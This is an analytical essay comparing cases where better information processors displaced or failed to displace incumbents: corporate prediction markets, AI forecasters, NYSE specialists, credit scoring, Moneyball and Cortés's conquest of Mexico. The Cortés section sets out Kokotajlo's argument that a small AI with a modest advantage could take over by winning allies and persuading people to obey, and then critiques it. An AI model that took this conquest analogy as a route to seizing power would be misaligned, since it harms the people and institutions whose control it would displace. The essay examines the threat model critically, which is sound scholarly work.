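Hanson has spent years trying to sell internal prediction markets. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), he says that companies usually don't doubt that the markets are cheap and accurate, but still aren't interested. He thinks this is because organisations use forecasts for more than prediction. A manager has to win and keep support for a project, which is harder when a public market price puts its chance of success at 20%. Staff work hardest when a deadline looks neither certain nor hopeless, so an accurate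 estimate can hurt morale. And when a project fails, the manager wants to say that nobody could have foreseen it. According to *Heads In The Sand*, this excuse stops working once there is a record of people foreseeing the failure.

The head of Crowdcast, a company that sold such markets, said in Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) that customers wanted to stay anonymous because the results "may undermine the credibility of their awesome management". At one video game company, the closer people were to the top, the worse they forecast. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman say in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the intelligence agencies resist having their accuracy measured and prefer a critical review of the reasoning.

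But Hanson and Crowdcast were both selling something, and may have preferred to blame customers when it didn't sell. Google's executives let every employee see unflattering prices, and one executive joked about it. Koch's markets are a more interesting test. They were mostly about things like commodity prices, which no manager at Koch could be blamed for, and they were still running in September 2013, five and a half years after they began. Hanson's theory would predict this, but Koch is only one company.

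A less cynical explanation is that the forecasts seldom cover what a decision-maker needs to know. Stastny and Lehner give a fictional example of turning a report into a market question. The report describes a greater risk of widespread violence in a country, because one group might confront another group's militia. The market question is whether fighting between the groups will kill at least 100 people within a week before 1 January 2014. A forecast on that question is easy to score, but an official deciding whether to send a mediator wants to know what might start the fighting and what could prevent it.

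The readers in that study seem to have learned something from the reports besides the forecasts. In 32 of the 37 cases where a reader moved away from the probability the report implied, the new forecast was more accurate. Presumably the report's account of the causes was useful even when its conclusion was wrong.

A more accurate probability may not change a decision. Suppose a manager should delay a product launch if the chance of being ready is below 40%. If a forecast corrects her estimate from 75% to 60%, she should still launch on schedule. The most important questions may also be too secret to ask. Google had to leave some important projects out of its market because every employee could trade.

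In principle, a market can inform a decision directly by forecasting what will happen if the organisation takes it, as the Policy Analysis Market would have done with troops in Saudi Arabia, but such forecasts are hard to use. Suppose traders bet on a company's sales next year if the board fires the chief executive. They know that the board will probably do so only if business is already going badly, so they predict low sales. Even if the price is perfectly accurate, the board would be wrong to conclude that firing the chief executive reduces sales.

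I find it hard to separate the two explanations with the evidence available, and they can both be true.

 Hanson's fits best where a forecast would embarrass someone in charge, and the other where the question is about strategy or causes.

### Public markets and AI forecasters

The Policy Analysis Market would have started with $10,000 of the testers' money, whereas traders on the public prediction market Polymarket bet more than $3 billion on the 2024 US presidential election alone. A court ruling that year let its American rival Kalshi offer election contracts too, and in October 2025 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket. Much of the growth has little to do with informing decisions, since most of the money on Kalshi is bet on sport.

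Public markets now offer bets of the kind that got the Pentagon's project cancelled. In January 2026 an anonymous Polymarket trader made about $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him. Many people suspected that the trader had inside information. If they were right, the bet made the market price a better forecast, but it also let someone profit from a military secret and perhaps warned Maduro.

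AI models have meanwhile become serious forecasters. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. In ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people forecast events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on the halved Brier scale and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4.5, so they probably match superforecasters or come close.

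There is little public evidence that governments or large companies now decide anything by either method. The British government opened an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020, but its forecasts are only advisory. The American agencies reportedly closed their analysts' market the same year. The clearest exception is MetaDAO, a tiny cryptocurrency organisation founded in 2023. It runs two markets on each proposal, one for the value of its token if the proposal passes and one for its value if it fails. The proposal passes if the first price is sufficiently higher. Traders can decide proposals this way only because the founders adopted the rule at the start, when there were no existing decision-makers to object.

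AI forecasters could remove some of the obstacles that corporate markets faced. A model doesn't need a crowd of traders, can forecast the outcome of a secret project without revealing it to the whole company, and can explain its reasoning. A manager can also consult one privately, without creating a public record that might later embarrass her. This privacy makes her more likely to ask for a forecast, but it also makes an unwelcome one easier to ignore.

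## Cases in which the better information processor won

The six newcomers described so far failed to displace existing institutions, but better information processors sometimes succeed. Computers have taken over most of the work of stock exchange specialists and much of the work of loan officers, and statistics changed how baseball clubs pay their players. The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a much older and more doubtful case, included because people have used it to argue that a small group with better judgement can take over a country.

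### The specialists on the New York Stock Exchange

Until October 2006, people traded most of the shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange by hand on its floor. Each stock had a specialist, a trader who matched buyers with sellers and had to trade with his own money when one side was missing. He earned part of his income from the spread, the gap between his buying price and his slightly higher selling price.

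A computer can do this more cheaply because it changes its prices faster. Suppose a specialist is offering to buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.04 when news makes it worth $20.10. If someone buys from him before he reacts, he loses six cents a share. He needs a wide spread on his ordinary trades to cover such losses. A program that corrects its prices within a thousandth of a second suffers fewer of them, so it can offer to buy at $20.01 and sell at $20.03 and still make money. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld tested this in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), using the NYSE's gradual introduction of automatic price updates in 2003. More automated trading narrowed the spreads, mainly for large companies.

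The floor lost its dominance within five years, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets:

| Trading in NYSE-listed shares | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading that took place on the NYSE | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Time the NYSE took over a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
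| Shares traded per day on all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

Multiplying the first row by the third suggests that the NYSE handled about 1.7 billion shares a day in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009. These estimates are rough, because the percentages are for single months and the volumes are for longer periods. But the exchange seems to have kept most of its old business while its rivals got all the growth.

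Regulation explains the timing of this change better than technology does. Shares listed on Nasdaq, the NYSE's main rival, had already traded electronically for more than a decade. A rule protected the NYSE's floor by banning "trading through", which meant trading at a worse price than another exchange was displaying. If the floor showed shares for sale at $20.02 and an electronic market had them at $20.03, a buyer had to try the floor first, even if they would gladly have paid the extra cent for an instant trade. The price might change before anyone on the floor answered. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which ended this protection for prices that a human had to honour by hand. Nearly everyone who commented on the old rule thought it was badly out of date. The NYSE opened its prices to fully automated trading in 2006.

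The trading firms that replaced the specialists put their computers next to the exchanges' own, sent huge numbers of orders and cancelled most of them. Many exchanges paid these firms a small rebate on each share they traded this way. Unlike the specialists, most of the firms had no duty to keep trading when prices fell. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index was briefly down about 9%, and some of them stopped trading. At an SEC roundtable the next month, Larry Leibowitz of the NYSE's parent company said that a "tightly controlled duopoly" had given way to intense competition, but he listed the lack of traders with such a duty among the new problems. He had an interest in saying so, and the specialists' obligations had not prevented the crash of 1987.

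The NYSE absorbed electronic trading, which displaced its specialists. The exchange's owners merged it with Archipelago, an electronic exchange, in 2006. In June 2010 the combined group, NYSE Euronext (2010), reported a 38.6% share of trading in NYSE-listed stocks. The original exchange had only about 26%, according to the SEC's chair in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Schapiro Talks About Market Structure, 'Flash Crash'* (2010). In 2008 the NYSE replaced the specialists with "designated market makers", who had fewer privileges, and electronic trading firms such as Citadel Securities later bought many of those posts.

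Brokers could send their orders to another market, so the newcomers did not need the specialists' permission. But they needed the SEC to change a rule, and the NYSE's 79% share in January 2005 suggests that the rule had done much to protect the exchange.

### Credit scores and loan officers

In the 1950s a loan officer decided whether to lend by reading an applicant's papers and usually seeing the applicant in person. Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, started a company in 1956 to replace this judgement with a score. Their method gave points for facts such as years in the same job, with weights calculated from earlier loans. They wrote to 50 lenders offering to build a scoring system, and only one replied.

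A score that ranks applicants better can raise approvals and reduce the default rate simultaneously. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan on which the lender makes $200 if they repay and loses $3,800 if they don't. These figures are invented:

| | Loan officer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 500 | 700 |
| Defaults | 25 (5%) | 28 (4%) |
| Earned on good loans | $95,000 | $134,400 |
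| Lost on bad loans | $95,000 | $106,400 |
| Profit | $0 | $28,000 |

The best-known evidence comes from American mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, introduced automated underwriting software in 1995. It uses credit records and facts about the loan and the property to recommend whether to accept the loan. Three researchers at Freddie Mac (Gates, Perry and Zorn) compared the company's software with human underwriters on loans whose outcomes were already known. The underwriters would have accepted roughly half of the loans and the software nearly nine in ten, yet the software predicted defaults more accurately. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants*, the researchers also concluded that the software discriminated less than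 the traditional process.

Freddie Mac was testing its own product, so some caution is in order. The test also covered only loans that a lender had already made. Nobody can see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, which is a weakness in most evidence about credit scoring. But lenders, who were risking their own money, adopted the software quickly. In *Automated Underwriting*, Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), who also worked for Freddie Mac, called it a "tool of choice" in mortgage lending.

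Loan officers could not keep control of lending decisions as doctors had kept control of diagnosis, because they worked for managers who were responsible for the losses and could take those decisions away. Mortgage lenders could ignore underwriting software, but they might then have had more trouble selling their loans. The law also helped. Federal rules that followed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 explicitly allowed statistically sound scoring systems, and a lender accused of discrimination could defend a formula more easily than one employee's impression of an applicant.

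Automated underwriting did not fully replace human underwriters. In its early years, *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization* (Passmore and Sparks, 1997) predicted that the software would make low-risk borrowers cheaper to process but save much less on high-risk ones. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) reported that people still assessed the riskier subprime loans by hand. The software did not consider rent or utility payments and could not assess people with little or no credit history. It also accepted whatever figures the lender entered, which was a serious problem in 2006, when mortgage fraud was rising.

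Scoring changed who could borrow, and how much. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024) compared places where lenders had adopted different early systems, to separate the effect of automation from the effect of the new lending rules. Freddie Mac's system raised the share of loans that were large relative to the borrower's income by around 30%, and house prices boomed early in the places most exposed to it. A formula can also lose accuracy because people rely on it. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) found that models based on older mortgages underestimated defaults once lenders were selling most of their loans. Lenders had less reason to collect information about a borrower if the buyer would look only at the score.

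Even so, few lenders went back to human judgement, and many would now struggle to. National Mortgage News' *Improving underwriting will mean making inclusive automated models* reports that many lenders lack staff who can underwrite a complicated loan by hand, and that many younger underwriters have only ever worked with automation. A lender with no skilled underwriters keeps its formal authority over loans but can no longer check the software's recommendations itself.

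Most banks adopted credit scoring and kept their customers, but Capital One went further by running its credit card business through statistical experiments. Two consultants, Richard Fairbank and Nigel Morris, had the plan in 1988, and more than a dozen banks turned them down before Signet, a regional bank in Virginia, hired them. Signet made the business a separate company, Capital One, in 1994, and a larger bank bought the rest of Signet three years later. Capital One is now one of the largest banks in the United States.

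Fair and Isaac needed permission from banks, though not from loan officers, and took decades to get it. Fairbank and Morris needed only one bank to agree.

### Oakland's cheap hitters

In 2002 the Oakland Athletics won 103 baseball games, the same number as the New York Yankees, with a payroll of about $40 million against the Yankees' $126 million. Michael Lewis's *Moneyball* (2003) attributes this to Oakland's general manager, Billy Beane, who used statistics to find good players whom other clubs undervalued.

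The most famous example concerns two ways of measuring a hitter. *On-base percentage* is roughly how often he reaches base, including by a walk, which the pitcher gives him by throwing too many bad pitches. *Slugging percentage* is the average number of bases he gains from hits each time he bats, leaving out walks. It rewards powerful hitting, which scouts and crowds like. Here are two invented hitters, each with 600 turns at bat:

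| | Patient hitter | Power hitter |
|---|---|---|
| Walks | 100 | 30 |
| Hits | 130 | 155 |
| Bases gained from hits | 200 | 265 |
| On-base percentage | .383 | .308 |
| Slugging percentage | .400 | .465 |

Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, used data from 1999 to 2004 to compare how much hitting skills contributed to wins with how much clubs paid for them. A point of on-base percentage contributed about twice as much to winning as a point of slugging, so the patient hitter was more valuable than the power hitter. But clubs paid more for slugging. In a formula for the logarithm of salary, the weight on slugging was between 2.05 and 3.10 in each of the first four years, while the weight on on-base percentage was between −0.13 and 1.36 and never statistically significant, according to the article's figures as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Moneyball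 Confirmed*. With weights of 2.5 and 0.5, the power hitter would earn about 13% more than the patient one. Oakland could therefore win games for less money by signing patient hitters.

Bill James, a night watchman at a cannery in Kansas, began publishing statistical analyses of baseball in 1977, and the clubs mostly ignored him for 25 years. His ideas changed who played only when someone with the authority to hire players, such as Beane, believed them. Beane did not have to convince the other clubs, and each season's results showed whether he was right.

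The rich clubs then copied him. The Boston Red Sox, whose new owner, John Henry, had made his fortune by trading on statistical rules, hired James and tried to hire Beane, who declined. Boston won the championship in 2004 with one of the largest payrolls in the league. Hakes and Sauer found that on-base skill was no longer underpaid that year. In a follow-up paper, *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency*, they linked the change to the spread of statistical knowledge among the clubs.

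Such a quick correction is a little hard to believe, because many players' 2004 salaries came from contracts they had signed before the book appeared. *A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis* also objects that clubs pay hitters to produce runs, not wins, so the original comparison may have been wrong. Yashiki and Nakazono (2021), in *Moneyball Revisited*, repeated the analysis, tried to remove a possible bias and reported some evidence against the hypothesis. The broad story is probably still right, but the bargain may have been smaller than the book suggested and may have lasted until about 2006.

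Using statistics to choose players can even hurt a club once every club knows the method. *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* points out that if clubs start to overpay for on-base skill, a general manager who ignores statistics may temporarily do better. Oakland did not have a winning season from 2007 to 2011. As with the hedge funds, copying removed much of the advantage, but in baseball the rivals were also far richer than Oakland.

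Beane did not need the rich clubs' permission, because he was hiring players they didn't much want and they had to play against him anyway. They were also free to adopt his method.

### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses this conquest, Francisco Pizarro's in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean in response to people who thought that an AI starting with few resources would need something like godlike technology to take over the world.

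Cortés had perhaps a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan and knew almost nothing about the country. He had so little support from Spain that its governor in Cuba sent an army to arrest him. His weapons were better than the Aztecs', but his men could still be killed and his guns were slow. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He suggests that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning the Spaniards had learned from earlier conquests. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. He concludes that if a modest advantage was enough for Cortés, a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people think.

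Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, points out that Cortés and his men knew much more about the wider world than the Aztecs did. The Spaniards had printed books, maps and ships, and could send home for help. The Aztecs had no way of finding out where the strangers came from or how many more there were. Nobody measured whether Cortés was the better information processor, and within Mexico he probably wasn't, at least at first. He depended on interpreters, chiefly an enslaved woman called Malintzin. The emperor, Moctezuma, sent painters to record the Spaniards' numbers, horses and ships, and had messengers in every town they passed through.

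Much of the evidence for Cortés's cunning also comes from Cortés. Writing to the king to justify an illegal expedition, he claimed to have taken Moctezuma prisoner within about a week and ruled the empire through him for months. Townsend thinks it more likely that Cortés was a guest until April 1520 and seized Moctezuma only when the army from Cuba arrived. Kokotajlo's summary largely follows the older account.

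Historians now give much more of the credit to indigenous allies. Cortés counted about 900 Spanish soldiers before the final campaign. By Kokotajlo's own figures, 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors fought beside them, so the Spaniards made up about 1% of the army or less. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021) says the invasion would have been impossible without such groups, who also supplied food, shelter and knowledge of the land. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books and calls the question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated an empire misleading. Stefan Rinke, who wrote one of the eight books, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples.

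Kokotajlo accepts that the army was mostly indigenous and counts recruiting it as part of Cortés's skill. But local leaders often made the alliances for their own reasons. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards, then decided the Spaniards were useful against an old enemy, and may have thought they were using Cortés.

The effect of disease is harder to judge. Smallpox arrived with the army from Cuba in the spring of 1520 and reached Tenochtitlan that autumn, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, rejects both a revisionist claim that the outbreak was mild and the old estimate that it killed half the population. One Spanish soldier estimated that more than a quarter died. So many people fell ill at once that often nobody could bring them food or water. The disease killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who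 had expelled the Spaniards, after 80 days in power. His young successor had no time to secure the loyalty of the subject towns by war, as new rulers usually did, and Cortés won many of them over one by one.

When readers said that he had underrated disease, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such takeovers might need a period of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. He replied that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, and that Cortés still had to fight his way into a heavily defended city. This shows that disease alone was not enough, but not that Cortés could have won without it. Afonso's conquests, which did not involve plague, are better evidence for Kokotajlo's view, though Afonso had Portuguese ships and more support from home.

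Townsend gives technology a bigger role than either side of this argument does. She agrees that without allies the Spaniards would have starved or lost to greater numbers. But she thinks the allies stayed because Spanish horsemen could burn their towns, and because ships kept arriving with men, horses and gunpowder. After the Aztecs captured some 40 Spaniards in one battle, many allies left. In Cortés's account, they came back just after another ship had brought supplies.

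Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the army from Cuba, led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, with weapons and a background similar to those of Cortés. He found no rich empire and no ally like Tlaxcala, and only four of the party survived. Kokotajlo says that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions ended similarly, but does not count them heavily against the pattern because they found no empire to conquer. They do suggest that Spanish experience helped little without local people who wanted the same war. The evidence that allies mattered is therefore much stronger than the evidence that cunning did, and disease and technology both probably mattered more than cunning too.

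Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in 1519 with Moctezuma's permission. Townsend argues that Moctezuma could not risk a battle with heavy losses in front of his own capital, because his subject towns might have rebelled. Cortés later returned without permission to destroy the city, but he could not have done it without Tlaxcala's consent. The Tlaxcalans kept some self-government under Spain for the rest of the century. Carballo suggests they had probably expected more, because the empires they knew collected tribute and otherwise left people to run their own affairs.

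## What separates the failures from the successes

Even the successful newcomers usually depended on someone else's decision. Cortés, for example, needed the Tlaxcalans, and Fair and Isaac needed bank managers. In the table, a newcomer "could act alone" if it could implement its answers without the incumbent's agreement.

| Case | Advantage | Who held the decision | Could act alone | Capacity limit | Incumbent's response | Outcome |
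|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematicians | 5% more plywood, half the scrap at one plant; untested nationally | Gosplan | No | Computing power | Allowed local uses, kept its prices and national plan | Part absorbed, part neutralised |
| Pentagon analysts | Unmeasured on weapons; probably right about attrition | Defense secretary; president and generals in wartime | No | None evident | Hired rival analysts | Absorbed, but ignored on Vietnam |
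| Diagnostic programs | 92% right against 80% in Leeds; MYCIN level with specialists | Doctors | No | None evident | Tried them, then mostly stopped | Mostly neutralised |
| XCON | Probably better than staff; no direct comparison | Digital's managers | No | Digital's own orders | Took over the program | Absorbed |
| Quantitative funds | Medallion made 39% a year after fees | The funds, within regulators' rules | Yes | About $10 billion for Medallion | Copied methods, hired staff | Partly absorbed |
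| Prediction markets and forecasters | Typical error 13% smaller at Ford; Brier score 35% lower than intelligence analysts' market | Managers and officials | No | None evident | Read, ignored or closed them | Mostly neutralised |
| Electronic trading | Small orders took 0.7 seconds, not 10.1 | Brokers, within SEC rules | Yes, once the rules changed | None evident | Merged with an electronic exchange | Specialists displaced; exchange survived |
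| Credit scores | Accepted nearly 90% of test loans, not half, and predicted defaults better | Lenders' managers | No | None evident | Adopted them | Loan officers mostly displaced; banks survived |
| Oakland Athletics | As many wins as the Yankees for a third of the payroll | Oakland's general manager | Yes | One team's places | Copied the method | Absorbed by richer clubs |
| Cortés | Unmeasured | Aztec and Tlaxcalan rulers | Yes, with allies | None evident | Let him in, then fought | Aztec rulers displaced |

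The failures and successes differ less than their labels suggest, because the labels depend on who counts as the incumbent. If it is whoever used to do the work, XCON was a success, since it took over most of the technical editors' routine checks. But credit scoring was a failure if the incumbent is the institution that employed those workers, and so was Oakland, whose rich rivals copied its methods and kept their wealth.

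Only Cortés clearly replaced the institution at the top, and his case has the weakest evidence of superior information processing. Among the modern cases, Capital One came closest to replacing an institution. It outgrew the bank that had hired its founders, but only by becoming a large bank itself.

### Who could say yes

Three of the four processors that succeeded could act alone, compared with one of the six that failed. That fits the idea that better processors fail because they lack authority. But if the four that could act alone had been chosen at random from the ten, at least three of them would have been successes about 12% of the time. A simple version of the idea also doesn't explain why hedge funds, which could trade as they liked, did not take over finance, or why credit scores succeeded with no authority at all.

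Aghion and Tirole's model helps to explain credit scoring. Suppose a boss considers letting a subordinate decide. If only one of them knows which project is best for him or her, that project goes ahead whoever holds the right to decide, because the other has nothing better to suggest. The boss loses something only when both are informed and want different projects. If each puts the same effort into finding out as before, her average loss from handing over the decision is

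*E* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *B*,

where *E* and *e* are the chances that the boss and the subordinate are informed, *B* is what her favourite project is worth to her, and *c* is the fraction of that value she gets on average from his favourite.

If a project is worth $1 million to her, *E* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6, handing over the decision costs her $100,000 when the subordinate has a 50% chance of being informed and $180,000 when he has a 90% chance. The cost is higher when he is better informed because she can already use his advice whenever she has no view of her own. In the model, the benefit of giving up the decision is that he investigates harder when nobody can overrule him. That is no reason to give authority to a program like MYCIN, which runs the same analysis whether or not it can be overruled.

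A boss loses little by delegating when each decision matters little, when she knows little about it, or when her subordinate shares her goals. Consumer lending meets all three conditions. One loan hardly matters to a bank, nobody at head office has met the applicant, and managers choose what the credit score should predict and where to set the cut-off. A national plan is the opposite case. Gosplan let local planners optimise the cutting of metal, which changed little for Gosplan, but kept control of prices, which affected everything it did.

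Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss cannot really give away the right to make a decision, because she can always overturn the result. On this view, she can at most informally promise a subordinate not to interfere. Enthoven's office had something like that promise from McNamara, and it lost much of its influence when he left. Gosplan's advisers did not fully control even their own research. Gosplan's research institute could suggest topics, but the departments had to request them, and Gosplan's chairman approved the research plan every year (Kushnirsky 1982).

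Lack of authority therefore explains why the Soviet planners and the Vietnam analysts failed, and why most of the unused forecasts were ignored. It partly explains the failure of the diagnostic programs, though many doctors had permission to use one and didn't bother. Challengers that succeeded without authority needed someone above the incumbent who would gain from the change. Bank managers gained from better lending decisions, whereas Westmoreland's superiors would have had to admit that their strategy was failing.

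### Resources, copying and limits

EMI had the CAT scanner, a patent and several years' lead, but it lacked people to train hospital staff and service a machine much more complicated than hospitals were used to. General Electric and Technicare already had those people, along with a reputation for selling medical equipment. The two companies took the scanner apart, copied its essential features and improved on them. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. The collapse of its scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to another company in 1979, and in October of that year Hounsfield, who invented the scanner, shared a Nobel Prize for it.

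Teece thinks EMI could probably have gained the missing skills by partnering with a company like Siemens. He says that if incumbents have a complete monopoly of the specialised resources needed for an easily copied product, they could conceivably take all the profits.

This fits XCON, which was useless without Digital's products and factories, and the medical programs, which needed someone to examine the patient and take responsibility for the treatment. Katsenelinboigen makes a similar point about Soviet mathematical economics. He believed the methods would be much more useful after political and market reform, and that critics who called the effort a "golden cage" underestimated what a reformed economy would need.

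Teece adds that incumbents can rarely monopolise a specialised resource without a government's help. The New York Stock Exchange had that help while the SEC's old rule protected prices on its floor. Its electronic rivals could buy computers from anyone, and once the rule changed, they took most of the trading in its stocks.

This explanation is too easy to apply, because almost any failure lacked something that one can call a complementary resource in hindsight. It is convincing for EMI because servicing and training were identifiable and two competitors had them. It explains much less about prediction markets. Google had the traders, the software and the money, and most companies like it still dropped their markets.

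How easily a method can be copied explains who profited from it better than whether anyone used it. Oakland lost its advantage because other clubs copied it, and competition reduced the returns on Khandani and Lo's trading strategy. But lenders could copy credit scoring too, and it spread because they did. Any hospital could have adopted the Leeds program's method, but hardly any did. If copying were the main obstacle, the Leeds method should have been widely imitated.

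Capacity limits matter most for the hedge funds. They are the only failure in which the newcomer had the authority to act, plenty of money and a method that rivals struggled to copy. Computing power also limited the Soviet planners, at least if they wanted a detailed national plan. A score or a diagnostic program has no such limit, because using it for another applicant or patient doesn't make it less accurate.

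Bad data reduced the advantage of the better information processor in several cases but determined the outcome in few of them. Gardner notes that Kantorovich's school never solved the Soviet planners' information problems, which would have required far more radical reform than it proposed. But Gosplan's own methods had the same problems, and lenders adopted mortgage software even though it could not detect false figures.

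### A small part of the job

Whether a newcomer displaces an incumbent depends on how much of the incumbent's job it can do. Several newcomers, including MYCIN and Good Judgment, outperformed incumbents at fewer tasks than their admirers claimed. But narrowness alone doesn't explain failure. Credit scores succeeded even though they do only one task, because that task was the main part of a loan officer's job.

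A formula from computing puts a number on this. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued against relying on large numbers of processors, because some parts of a program have to run one after another. If a share *s* of any job is information processing, and that part becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

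times faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, three of them spent on information processing. Making that part ten times faster cuts it to 18 minutes, and the job still takes 7.3 hours. If the answers arrived instantly, the job would take seven hours, so the gain can never exceed 10/7, or about 1.43 times.

| Share that is information processing | Gain if that part is 10 times faster | Gain if it is instant |
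|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

By one estimate, radiologists spend less than half their time reading images, so a program that read every scan instantly would let each handle fewer than twice as many patients. On an electronic exchange, receiving an order, finding a match and reporting the price are all information processing, so almost nothing is left for a person on the floor to do.

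The formula measures speed, so it leaves out the value of a better answer. A diagnosis that prevents an unnecessary operation saves far more time than the doctor spent making it. The formula is also valid only if the job stays the same, and the job often changes.

Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* describes three scientific programs run on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work in these programs could not be split among processors. Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to between 110 and 200 times, but the laboratory measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times. The researchers had given the bigger machine bigger problems, for example by simulating a physical object in finer detail. The work that could be split grew with the number of processors, while the rest stayed about the same size. Amdahl's limit still holds for a problem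 of fixed size, but people seldom keep running the same problem when they get a faster machine.

An organisation can also redesign the work to remove the slow part. American factories at first used electric motors to turn the shafts and belts that steam engines had turned. Each motor drove a group of machines, which had to stand where the shafts could reach them. In the 1920s many firms built new factories in which every machine had its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through the building, usually on one floor, and alter one department without stopping the others.

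David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after some three decades at less than 1%. Growth sped up in nearly every branch of manufacturing. New factory layouts were only part of the cause, since wages had also risen sharply and firms were investing heavily and changing how they hired and managed workers. Still, an estimate of electricity's benefit based on its effect in the old factories would have been far too low.

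Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach a similar conclusion for the whole American private business sector. They estimate that if no more tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In terms of Amdahl's formula, most of the growth came from raising *s*, and comparatively little from raising *k* alone. The estimate is rough because they used an AI research tool to work out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

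Their model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that people have strong reasons to direct their inventions at bottlenecks. MYCIN's developers did this on a small scale when they designed ONCOCIN to take up less of doctors' time. But better engineering could not have helped Enthoven in the same way, because his obstacle was General Westmoreland.

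### What a list of failures leaves out

All these explanations come from cases that people remembered, mostly because the outcome was striking, so they don't show how common failure is. Suppose 1,000 newcomers have a real advantage over an incumbent. Whether 100 or 900 of them fail, a historian could easily find six failures worth writing about, and the six chapters might be identical.

A list of failures can also suggest a false cause. Here are invented figures for the world with 100 failures:

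| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not act alone | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Could act alone | 20 | 180 | 10% |

Whether they could act alone made no difference, because 80% of the failures and 80% of the successes could not. Anyone who studied only the failures might conclude that this was why they failed.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how studying only successes can mislead researchers. Scholars had studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that their governments all tightly controlled workers, and concluded that this control helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how severely they repressed labour. The score accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among the East Asian countries, but only 7% across a much wider group of developing countries, where the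 more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

Adding four winners to the six failures makes comparison possible but does not remove the bias toward famous cases, because the winners are famous too. The ratio of six to four therefore does not measure how often better processors win. Dull successes are probably the largest missing group. Few people write books about spreadsheets replacing ledger clerks, and nobody finds that replacement puzzling. Many failures must also have left no record because the newcomer was never tested.

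*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that disputes about such bias sometimes get stuck on how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. The same difficulty arises with XCON and credit scoring, which can count as either failures or successes depending on whether the incumbent is defined as the employee or the employer.

### Methods that won late

Whether a case counts as a failure also depends on when one judges it. In 1990 Bill James would have counted as a failure, since baseball clubs had mostly ignored him for 13 years. Statistical scoring would also have counted as a failure in mortgage lending, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac automated only in 1995, almost four decades after Fair and Isaac started their company.

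Suppose a good method has a 3% chance of adoption each year. Even with no change in the methods themselves, 74% of such methods would still look like failures after ten years, 40% after thirty, and 22% after fifty.

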